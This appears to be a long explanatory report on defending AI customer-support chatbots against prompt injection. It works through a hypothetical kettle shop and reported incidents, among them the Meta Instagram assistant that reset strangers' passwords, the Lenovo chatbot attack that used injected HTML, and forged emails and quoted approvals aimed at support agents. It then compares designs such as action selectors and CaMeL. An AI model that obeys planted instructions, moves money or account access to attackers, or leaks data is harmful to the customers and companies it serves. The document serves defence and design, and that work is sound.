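|---|---|---|
| Maya's order record, for another customer | He gets her record | The lookup returns nothing |
| A £42 refund on Maya's order, to an attacker's card | The attacker gets £42 | The software rejects the request, because the order isn't his |
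| A refund on the customer's own two-year-old kettle | He gets £42 | The software rejects it, because the 30 days have passed |
| A second refund on the same order | He gets another £42 | The software finds the first refund and rejects it |
| A new address for a stranger's parcel | The parcel goes to the attacker | The software rejects the request, because the order isn't his |
| A refund on a recent kettle that he falsely claims is leaking | He gets £42 | He gets £42 |

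With checks, the refund tool accepts only an order number from the model. The software finds that order among the logged-in customer's purchases, reads the price and delivery date from the database, and confirms that the price is no more than £50 and that the shop hasn't already refunded the order. It then sends the money back to the card used for the purchase. The model can't choose the amount or the destination, so an attacker can't change either by manipulating the model.

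The software can't tell whether a kettle leaks, so a customer whose kettle works perfectly can still get £42 by lying, without any injection. He could have told the same lie to a human employee. The shop could ask for the kettle back before it pays, or limit each account to one automatic refund a year. Shops already use both measures against dishonest customers. An attacker who completely controls the model can then get no more than a customer who lies.

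Identity checks work less well when the instruction comes from someone outside the conversation. Suppose a hostile review contains an instruction to redirect the next parcel of whichever customer is using the chatbot. If that customer is Maya, she is logged in and the parcel is hers, so the request passes every ownership check. The shop also needs evidence that Maya wants the change. Its software could show her the old and new addresses and keep the old one until she clicks a button to confirm. Ordinary code has to write that message, because the model might describe the change as a routine security update.

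The software can also reduce the chatbot's permissions during a conversation. *Delegation Without Trust* mentions Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy and can narrow the permitted actions automatically but needs the user's approval to widen them. If Maya opens a conversation about a leak, the shop could switch off address changes until she asks for one through a menu, so that instructions hidden in the review could not make the chatbot change her address in the meantime.

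### Why stricter tool instructions are different

Kaya and colleagues cut attack success by 40% to 75% by adding stricter rules to the tool's instructions. That is a large improvement for very little work, but the model still controls whether the tool is used. Without the extra rules, hostile user messages led the models to misuse the notification tool in about 37% of runs, averaged over 11 models. A cut of 40% to 75% would lower that to between 9% and 22%. Even at 9%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Kaya and colleagues report only the range of the improvement, so a particular shop could do much better or worse.

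A permission check would have been simple in this case, because the site's developers had already decided which channel the notification tool should use and which topics mattered. The tool still let the model choose both. If the software had set the channel itself and accepted only topics from the developers' list, the model couldn't have sent the malicious link to the company-wide channel, however many times the attacker tried. A bug in the check could still let an attack through, but a programmer could find and fix it, and a model's 9% failure rate can't be fixed that way.

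Instructions to the model are still useful for rules that code cannot check. The kettle shop can tell the model to request a refund only after a customer has described a fault. The model will sometimes get this wrong, but the limits in the refund software cap the cost of the mistake.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant that could "resolve account issues from start to finish", including password resets, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Within weeks, attackers used it to take over other people's accounts.

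Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. In it, an attacker connects through a server near the target's home town, requests a password reset and opens a chat with the assistant. He asks it to link the target's account to his own email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and he uses it to reset the password.

The victims included the dormant Obama White House account, the beauty retailer Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

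Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 20,225 people, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The entry dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, about six weeks later. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that Meta counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, two-factor authentication was off and an outsider had probably logged in. The true number of victims may be lower, because some of the people who reset passwords and logged in may have been the real owners.

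Commentators disagreed about the cause. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, experts said this class of attack is known as prompt injection, while Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift blamed the architecture, because Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, since the hackers had simply asked the chatbot for what they wanted.

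Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". According to the letter, a bug in "a separate code path" meant that the system didn't compare the email address the person gave with the one on the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers.

Meta admits that the check was missing, and the check would have stopped the takeovers whatever the assistant had agreed to. The assistant was a confused deputy whether or not the takeovers also involved injection. They did only if Meta had told the assistant to accept new addresses from proven owners alone, and its instructions, like those of Chipotle's Pepper, aren't public. Meta's claim that the tool functioned as intended suggests that it hadn't given that instruction, but the company also has a reason to blame an ordinary bug rather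 than an assistant that strangers can manipulate.

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that two days later more users complained of losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Some of those users may have been late to notice the loss. Before relaunching the tool, Meta plans to make the system compare email addresses before every reset.

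Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, argued that Meta had probably blocked this tactic but that many others exist and "they cannot be blocked as a class". He concluded that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this job. His argument is convincing for ways to manipulate a model, since nobody can list them all. But comparing two email addresses outside the model works against all of them, because the model's output doesn't affect the result.

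Helping people who have lost access to their old email address is harder, because a strict comparison turns them away even though they may need account recovery most. Meta could let them prove their identity another way, for example from a device they have used before, but software outside the model would have to verify the proof. Two-factor authentication was such a check in this case, and the hackers said their method failed against every account that had it turned on.

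Smaller companies may have made the same mistake. Kaya and colleagues found 42 chatbots with custom tools. Leaked descriptions suggested functions such as password recovery, database access and writing emails, but the researchers couldn't see what checks the tools performed.

### Support agents that answer email

A website can ask a customer to log in before showing an order, but a support agent that answers email has to work out who wrote each message. Inti De Ceukelaire spoke about attacks on such agents at DEF CON in August 2026. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report that the work earned more than $50,000 in rewards in a few weekends.

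One of the flaws involves emailed transcripts, which many chat windows offer. The email comes from the company's real support address and contains whatever the visitor typed or got the chatbot to write. If the visitor can also choose the recipient, he can send anyone a message of his own in the company's name, and checking the sender won't expose it because the address is genuine.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say security teams tend to regard this as minor. It became more serious with a chatbot that could continue a conversation by email. The chatbot identified customers by the sender's name and address, which anyone can forge. The researchers used forged sender details and a simple prompt to make it send a customer a phishing email from the support address.

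The kettle shop could avoid the problem by sending transcripts only to the logged-in customer's confirmed address. The shop could make this safer still by emailing only a fixed sentence and a link to the transcript, which the customer could read after logging in. The email would then contain no text from the conversation.

A forged sender address is more dangerous if the agent can also look up bills or transfer money. Some agents took the sender's address as proof of identity, and the researchers could get a copy of the reply. Checking that an email is authentic doesn't necessarily help. In one scenario, the mail system correctly verified one address in a message, but the agent looked up the account for another.

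An email from a customer's own account may still contain someone else's instruction. Automatic out-of-office replies often repeat the subject line of the message they answer. While Maya is on holiday, an attacker pretending to be the shop can email her with an instruction in the subject line, and her automatic reply will send it to the shop's agent. The shop should therefore let an email start a request but require the customer to log in before the software changes anything.

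Some of the other flaws have little to do with language models. One agent limited how often a customer could guess a verification code, but it counted attempts separately for each way of writing the same email address, so a different spelling gave the attacker three more guesses. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also switch to a company's phone line, which may keep its own count. Counting attempts per account across all channels, in the software that issues the codes, would fix this.

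An agent that reads the whole support inbox can put the company's own accounts at risk. Services the company uses may send password reset codes to that inbox, and the researchers describe how planted instructions could make the agent pass a code to an outsider. A separate inbox for these accounts would keep the codes away from the agent.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't name the companies or say how many agents they tested, and it isn't always clear which scenarios worked on a live system and which only illustrate a weakness. Their findings are good evidence that these flaws exist but can't show how common they are.

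### Treating the reply as untrusted

Permission checks control what the model can do through its tools, but its reply can also cause harm when a browser displays it. In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, reported a flaw of this kind in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena.

The attack on Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, took a single message of about 400 characters. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the message began with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications, then asked for the answer in several formats, including HTML. The rest of the message made Lena include an image whose HTML contained hostile code. Lenovo's page inserted the reply unchanged, so the browser ran the code as part of the page.

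The code sent the browser's session cookies to the researchers. A website uses a session cookie to recognise someone who has already logged in, so whoever copies it can often use the site as that person. An attacker gains nothing from his own cookie, but Lena could also transfer a conversation to a human employee, and when the employee opened it, the code ran in the employee's browser too. In the report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the researchers describe this as a possible way into Lenovo's customer support platform.

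The researcher at the second bank suspected that a similar attack could reach the bank's staff, but he didn't test it. The Lenovo case makes his suspicion more plausible. The report also lists more serious possible consequences of a stolen login, such as installing backdoors and moving through the company's network. Lenovo took steps to protect its systems after the researchers disclosed the flaw, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025).

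The technique and its main defence, escaping, are both decades old. The second bank also adopted escaping. Before displaying text, the software replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes for those characters. For example, `<b>` makes the text after it bold, but `&lt;b&gt;` makes the browser show the characters `<b>`.

Programmers routinely escape what customers type, but they are more likely to forget to escape the chatbot's reply because it seems to come from their own system. The reply should be trusted no more than the customer's message, since the model can repeat or assemble anything an attacker asks for. The shop also has to escape both everywhere they appear, including the employees' dashboard and emailed transcripts. Escaping them only in the customer's chat window would have left Lenovo's employees exposed.

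Shops often want their chatbot to use bold type, lists and links, which plain escaping removes. The software can escape everything and then restore a short list of permitted formats. That list should exclude images, because an image's address can leak private data, as in ForcedLeak. If the kettle chatbot needs to show a picture of the Harbour, it can output the product number, and the shop's software can insert the picture from its own files.

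Links need a similar restriction. The software could allow only pages on the shop's own website, or a fixed list of pages that the model selects by name. Allowing the entire website is risky if customers can create profile pages there. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, as the expired domain in ForcedLeak shows. Few customers inspect a link before clicking, and a link in the shop's own chat window looks trustworthy.

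None of this prevents the chatbot from giving bad advice in plain words. If a poisoned review makes it tell Maya to phone a fake repair service, the reply contains no code, image or link. The software could remove phone numbers that don't belong to the shop, but the model could still name the service, and Maya could look it up.

### What a human approver can check

Companies often respond to these risks by having an employee approve sensitive actions. This helps only if the employee sees reliable information about the action, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe several ways to deceive the employee.

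An email can contain both a formatted and a plain-text version of its message. An employee's email program normally displays the formatted version, while the agent may read the plain-text one. An attacker can put a harmless request in the formatted version and an instruction to the agent in the plain-text one. The employee then approves a draft without seeing the text that led to it.

Quoted replies cause a similar problem. Some support systems display quoted lines in an email as earlier messages in the conversation. An attacker can therefore forge conversation history by typing a quotation in which the support team appears to have approved his refund. In one research example, the system displayed the quotation as a real message from the company, the agent took it for an internal approval, and a $4,200 refund followed.

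Citations can mislead an employee too. The researchers posted a comment with an invented promotional code on a company's forum, and the agent's search later found it. On the employee's screen, the cited comment looked like any other internal document.

The kettle shop could address all three by building the approval screen from its database. The employee would see the order, the price, the delivery date, any earlier refunds and the customer's message exactly as the model received it. The screen could also include a summary labelled as the model's, but the employee shouldn't have to rely on it. The software should record an approval only when a logged-in employee clicks a button, and should never treat text in a conversation as an approval.

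Approval also takes time, and people who approve almost everything soon stop reading closely. Suppose 100 refund requests a month pass all the software's checks, and each costs the shop £1.50 in employee time to review. The total is £150, so the employee has to stop at least four false £42 claims to cover it. He may not catch that many, because he has no better way than the software to tell whether a kettle leaks. The shop should probably let the software pay ordinary refunds and send an employee only the unusual ones, such as a third claim from the same customer or a refund above £50.

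## Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Permission checks examine an action after the model has selected it. A shop can also control what the model reads before that point. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the model's reply, which must not leak private data through a link or influence what an agent does later.

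A design that follows this principle assumes that the model may follow any instruction it reads, and limits the harm that can result. Unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on detecting the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably secure with today's kind of language model, so each of their six design patterns restricts what the agent can do. The most useful patterns for a support chatbot are the action selector, context minimisation and the dual-model design.

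### A late kettle

Suppose Maya has ordered another kettle and it hasn't come. She writes, "Order 20931 was due on Monday and it's Friday. I've been boiling water in a saucepan all week. Can I have some money off?" The shop gives a £5 credit on any order more than three days late, so she should get £5.

With the plain assembled prompt, the model reads her message, name and delivery note along with three retrieved passages. It looks up the order, reads the result and decides what to offer. It can apologise about the saucepan, explain where the parcel is and apply the £5 rule in one reply.

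Hostile text could enter this prompt in several places. A customer could type a fake notice from head office that grants £50 to anyone with a late parcel, or put the same notice in his name field. One retrieved passage could be a review whose author complains about a late delivery, then tells the chatbot to send people with missing parcels to a "tracing service" he owns. The model reads all of this before deciding about the money, so any of it could change the decision.

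### The action selector

An action selector limits the model to choosing from a list of actions that the shop wrote in advance. The model receives only the list and the customer's message. It outputs the name of an action and any detail the action needs, such as an order number. Ordinary software then carries out the action and shows the customer the result. The model never reads the result, so text in the shop's records can't influence what it does next.

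The kettle shop's list might contain five actions: show where an order is, credit a late order, start a return, show the returns policy, and pass the conversation to an employee. For Maya's message, the model outputs "credit a late order, 20931". The software confirms that the order is hers and four days late, then credits £5. Its reply doesn't mention the saucepan, because it only fills in the details in a sentence that somebody at the shop wrote months ago: "Sorry, order 20931 is 4 days late. We have credited £5."

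Neither the review nor the name field reaches the model, so instructions in them have no effect. The customer's message reaches it, and a fake notice from head office might well make the model choose the credit. But the list contains no £50 credit, and the software blocks the £5 credit if the parcel is on time. The design also stops people from using the model for free or getting embarrassing screenshots, because the customer never receives text written by the model.

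The shop has to choose the listed actions carefully. If they include changing an address, an attacker could trick Maya into pasting text that selects that action and supplies his own address. She would still need to confirm the change on a screen the model doesn't control.

The service is also poorer, because Maya can't ask for anything the shop didn't foresee and the model can't use one result to decide on the next step. An employee who saw that the courier had returned the parcel to the depot would offer to send it out again, but the selector can do so only if a developer has written that sequence as a single action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, in a case study of a file-management assistant, that this pattern moves most of the work into designing the predefined commands. Even "What about my other order?" is hard to answer, because the earlier result isn't in the prompt.

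### Context minimisation

Context minimisation lets a model write the reply but removes the customer's message first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to get a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software runs the query, deletes the message from the prompt, and has the model write a reply from the results. This design would have deleted Bakke's instruction to agree with everything before he offered $1 for the Tahoe.

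At the kettle shop, the model would turn Maya's complaint into a short record: order 20931, problem "late", request "money off". The software would look up the order, work out that the rule gives her £5, and delete her message. A model without tools would then read the record and the result and write an apology. It could explain the delay and the credit naturally, but it couldn't mention the saucepan unless the record had a field for it.

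How well this protects the shop depends on what text remains after the deletion. In a case study of a medical chatbot, a model summarises the patient's symptoms, and a doctor or a database supplies the diagnosis. Deleting only the patient's message leaves the summary, which can carry an injection into the prompt for the reply. Deleting the summary as well closes that route, but then the reply can't respond to anything the patient said. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider limiting the summary to fixed fields with no free text. They expect this to preserve most of the usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format. Maya's record works this way if "late" and "money off" come from menus.

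A customer can still lie to get a different record, for example by claiming that an on-time order was late, but the software checks the dates. The greater weakness is that the pattern removes only the customer's message. If the results include reviews or a name field, the model that writes the reply reads them, so the planted review can still recommend its tracing service.

The shop can answer some questions without composing a reply. In a case study of a chatbot for medication leaflets, a model finds the relevant passages and the customer sees only those. The kettle shop could show its returns policy this way, which would stop the chatbot from inventing a 60-day limit. A manipulative question could still make the model leave out a relevant passage, such as the one with the 30-day rule.

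### The dual-model design

Willison proposed the dual-model design in April 2023. It gives the tools to one model, the planner, and sends all untrusted text to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. When the planner needs something from a review, it calls the reader. Ordinary software stores the reader's answer under a label, and the planner can put the label in a reply or pass it to a tool without reading the answer itself.

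In CaMeL, a version from 2025, the planner writes the whole plan as a program before either model has read any untrusted text. For Maya's complaint, the program might be:

```
order = look_up(20931)
advice = reader("What can a customer with a late parcel do?", passages)
if order.days_late > 3:
    credit(order, 5)
send("Sorry your order is late. " + advice)
```

The search results in `passages` include the planted review. The review can make the reader recommend the tracing service, and Maya will then receive that advice in the reply. But it can't add a refund or a change of address, because the planner finished the program before the reader received the review. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result in a formal model of such agents. In that model, an injection can't add a call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses the wrong answer.

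A wrong answer matters most where the plan branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack at such a point "branch steering" and demonstrates it on agents that operate a web browser. The agents' plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, which took the agent to a website of their choice. The kettle shop would be open to a similar attack if its plan refunded the full price whenever the reader judged from a delivery note that a parcel was lost. In the program above, the branch depends on `days_late`, a number from the order system that no customer can write.

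The design suits a personal assistant, whose user has nothing to gain by attacking it, but it leaves a larger gap for a shop. The planner takes its instructions from the user, so at the kettle shop it would read the customer's message, including the fake notice, and it can call the refund tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern still allows injections in the user's own prompt. The shop could have the reader handle the customer's message too and return only a choice from a fixed list, but that would make the design an action selector with an extra model.

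### What the reader may pass on

If the planner can't read any untrusted text, it can't base a decision on what the text says. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relaxed this rule by letting the reader pass on numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction written by the attacker.

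In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, the reader converted each review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The planner received the median of each and the number of reviews. A hostile reviewer could get a bad kettle a score of 10, but one such score among twenty honest ones would barely move the median. Fifty fake reviews would move it, just as they would mislead human shoppers, and Jacob and colleagues accept that such misleading content remains possible.

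Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose something similar for a chatbot that summarises reviews. A model processes each review in isolation and sorts it into fixed categories such as "easy to use", so an injection affects only the review that contains it. The kettle shop's chatbot could then tell a customer that 6 of 40 reviewers complained of a leak, but it couldn't say the leak was at the base unless the shop had made a category for that.

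*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser design in which the reader sends the planner compact hints. In tests, this preserved much of the agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks, and the size of the hints controlled the trade-off between usefulness and security. The design has no formal guarantee. If the hints are ordinary text, a shop has reason to be wary of them, since even a short one can contain an instruction.

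The separation also fails if software later gives the reader's text to another model as an instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a summary of all the applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent's planner never read the planted instruction, but its program inserted the summary into a request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the entire request as trusted. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A shop with one agent for complaints and another for refunds could make the same mistake. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read.

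### What each attacker could still change

The table compares the designs in the late-kettle conversation. It leaves out permission checks, which would narrow every entry that involves a tool.

| Design | Malicious message | Planted review | Name field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assembled prompt | Any tool call and the whole reply | Any tool call and the whole reply, in Maya's conversation | Any tool call and the whole reply |
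| Action selector | Which action on the list runs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Context minimisation with fixed fields | Which request the software runs | The wording of the reply, if the results include reviews | The wording of the reply, if the results include the name |
| Dual-model design | The plan, and so any tool call | The advice in the reply | The reader's answer, if the reader receives the name |
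| Dual-model design with fixed values only | The plan, and so any tool call | A score or a category | A score or a category, if the reader receives the name |

Context minimisation mainly protects the shop from its customers, and the dual-model design is mainly a defence against reviewers who target customers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to suffice for every threat. The kettle shop could use an action selector for anything that pays out money or moves a parcel, and a separate model without tools to answer questions about kettles. A planted review could then mislead a customer but couldn't trigger a refund, and a customer who manipulated the model without tools could affect only the text of its replies.

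### The furniture retailer's chatbot

In a case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a furniture retailer's chatbot can answer questions and take only those actions that customers can already take on the website, such as scheduling an installation.

The search excludes reviews, so everything it can find comes from inside the company. An employee could plant an injection in that material, but the company could presumably find out who did it. If the knowledge base is too large to check by hand, the company could screen it with an injection detector. The remaining risk is the text that customers type.

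Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect two kinds of harm from prompt injection in a furniture company's chatbot. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting a prompt that looks up the customer's data and sends it out through a link or an image. Or a customer might get the chatbot to say something off-topic, funny or insulting about the company and publish a screenshot. In health care and finance, even a remark about a competitor could break advertising rules. They conclude that the largest problem for the furniture chatbot is keeping it on topic.

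One of the three designs compared is a topic classifier, which wrongly refuses some customers but doesn't limit the chatbot's usefulness too severely. Its weakness is that it classifies each message as a whole, so a customer who asks about a sofa and requests a Python script in the same message may get both an answer and the script.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat the action selector as a stricter topic classifier. The system compares the message with a list of requests that an honest customer might make, for example by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and goes ahead only if one is close enough. This blocks off-topic requests, but also honest ones that the developers didn't think of. An attacker may be able to write a message whose embedding falls near a listed request. They consider this tolerable because every request on the list is presumably safe to carry out. That holds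 only if the software carries out the listed request itself. If it instead passes the customer's message to an agent with tools, the agent also receives any injection in the message.

When a model has to summarise or format the result, one suggested defence is context minimisation, which removes the customer's message first. The message then can't make the model turn the answer into a malicious link.

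The case study doesn't recommend one of these designs over the others. A summary table marks the action selector and context minimisation as applicable to this chatbot and leaves the dual-model design unmarked. That omission makes sense if no outsider can write to the knowledge base.

The kettle shop can't adopt the conclusion unchanged. Its search covers reviews and its chatbot can pay out money, so it has a bigger problem than keeping the chatbot on topic.

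### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

The furniture case study uses arguments rather than measurements to compare its designs. Other researchers have tested designs related to the dual-model one, mostly on simulated office work. Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without their restriction to fixed values.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
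|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings by email | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent performed no worse, apparently because two numbers per review gave it enough information, although it bought the right product less than a quarter of the time in either version. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports, which its planner could no longer read. A complaint about a kettle is more like a bug report than a star rating, so a support chatbot would probably also perform worse wherever the details of a complaint matter.

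Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models in systems of several cooperating agents. Averaged over the models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers therefore added a description of the output format to every tool. Doing the same would be little work for a shop whose chatbot has three tools.

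GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that a strong model makes the design unnecessary, because stronger attacks might have succeeded. An experiment by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, supports this warning. They took 40 office tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted every attack and rewrote the attacks so that each stayed on the subject of the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and altered the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 then succeeded against the undefended model. A planted review that recommends a repair service is similar because it is on topic and changes only the reply.

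CaMeL let one of the 40 rewritten attacks through, and a filter that uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions let three through. But the agent completed only 11 of the 40 tasks with CaMeL and 36 with the filter. The difference in attacks could easily be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is too large for that. On these figures, a shop would choose the filter. The experiment didn't test attackers who adapted to the filter, and its advantage might shrink against them.

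Such designs may also need rules about individual tool calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a planner that labels data and checks each consequential action against a policy. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection in the benchmark. Practical attacks got past every planner in the comparison, including FIDES, when the checks were off. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when the policies were enforced, but its added mechanisms reduced the tasks completed by 6.3% without the checks.

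Planning in advance seems to reduce performance more when the plan is longer. Foerster and colleagues found that large commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance when they had to plan every click on a computer screen in advance. Those plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five in an office benchmark. Handling Maya's complaint takes three or four calls, so a support chatbot should be among the easier cases, but none of these experiments included one.

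### Whether customers need open conversation

An obvious objection to an action selector is that operators only recently replaced a similar design. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes how older support bots sorted each message into a fixed list of intents, such as a billing issue or an order status. The list gave operators clarity and control, but language models replaced it because they could handle a wide range of questions with little special training and their replies sounded more human.

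*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support bot that went through this change in production. It began as a decision tree with prewritten answers. An intermediate version used a language model to classify the customer's intent but kept the fixed paths, which made it close to an action selector. The developers then adopted an agent that reads each tool's result before deciding what to do next. They found the agent simpler to extend, because adding a procedure to the old bot meant maintaining the transitions between separate blocks. This limitation mainly affected the developers, but customers would also notice that the intermediate version lacked the new agent's lookup for missing applications.

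The reply to the objection is that most customers want one of a few things, which a list can cover. The largest example is Fargo, the assistant in Wells Fargo's banking app. According to VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*, the bank's software first removes personal details from the customer's message. A Google model then identifies what the customer wants and what it concerns, such as a savings account, and the bank's own systems do everything else. Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, said that none of the data interfaces pass through the model. If so, a hostile payment reference like the one at bunq would never reach it. The bank designed the system for privacy, but the design also protects against planted text.

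Fargo handled 245.4 million interactions in 2024, up from 21.3 million the year before, and has since passed a billion, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Says Convenience and Personalization Drive Adoption of Virtual Assistant*. The tasks are routine: sending money, paying bills, finding a routing number, checking a balance. These figures show that such a design can work at a large scale. They don't show what share of requests it can handle, because they count interactions rather than solved problems, and a customer who rephrases a question three times adds three to the total. When a customer repeats a request over two or three turns, the assistant says it doesn't understand and offers a human, according to American Banker's *How Wells Fargo is deploying the White House's AI Bill of Rights*.

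*Agent-S* (2025) describes a support agent for sellers that follows written procedures and chooses every step from a shared table of permitted actions. The agent did well in artificial conversations and in-house live chats, and its developers planned to release it to all sellers. It must also handle the responses that its actions return, so it is less strictly separated from them than an action selector is.

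There is also evidence against the assumption that requests are simple. Nearly half of the real exchanges in the study by Liu and colleagues involved more than one of the operator's rules, and Maya's message combines a complaint with a request for money. An action selector can choose several actions for one message, but it has more chances to miss something when a message combines requests.

A shop can measure this by sorting a few hundred old messages and counting how many a short list would cover. If the list covers 90% of the kettle shop's 3,000 monthly messages, employees handle the other 300. At £1.50 of staff time each, those messages cost £450 a month. If the list covers only 70%, the cost is £1,350.

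The shop could send most of the leftover messages to the model that has no tools. Customers could then talk freely about anything that doesn't involve money or an address. Maya could still get a reply promising a discount that the software won't apply, and an employee would have to honour it or explain to her why the shop won't.
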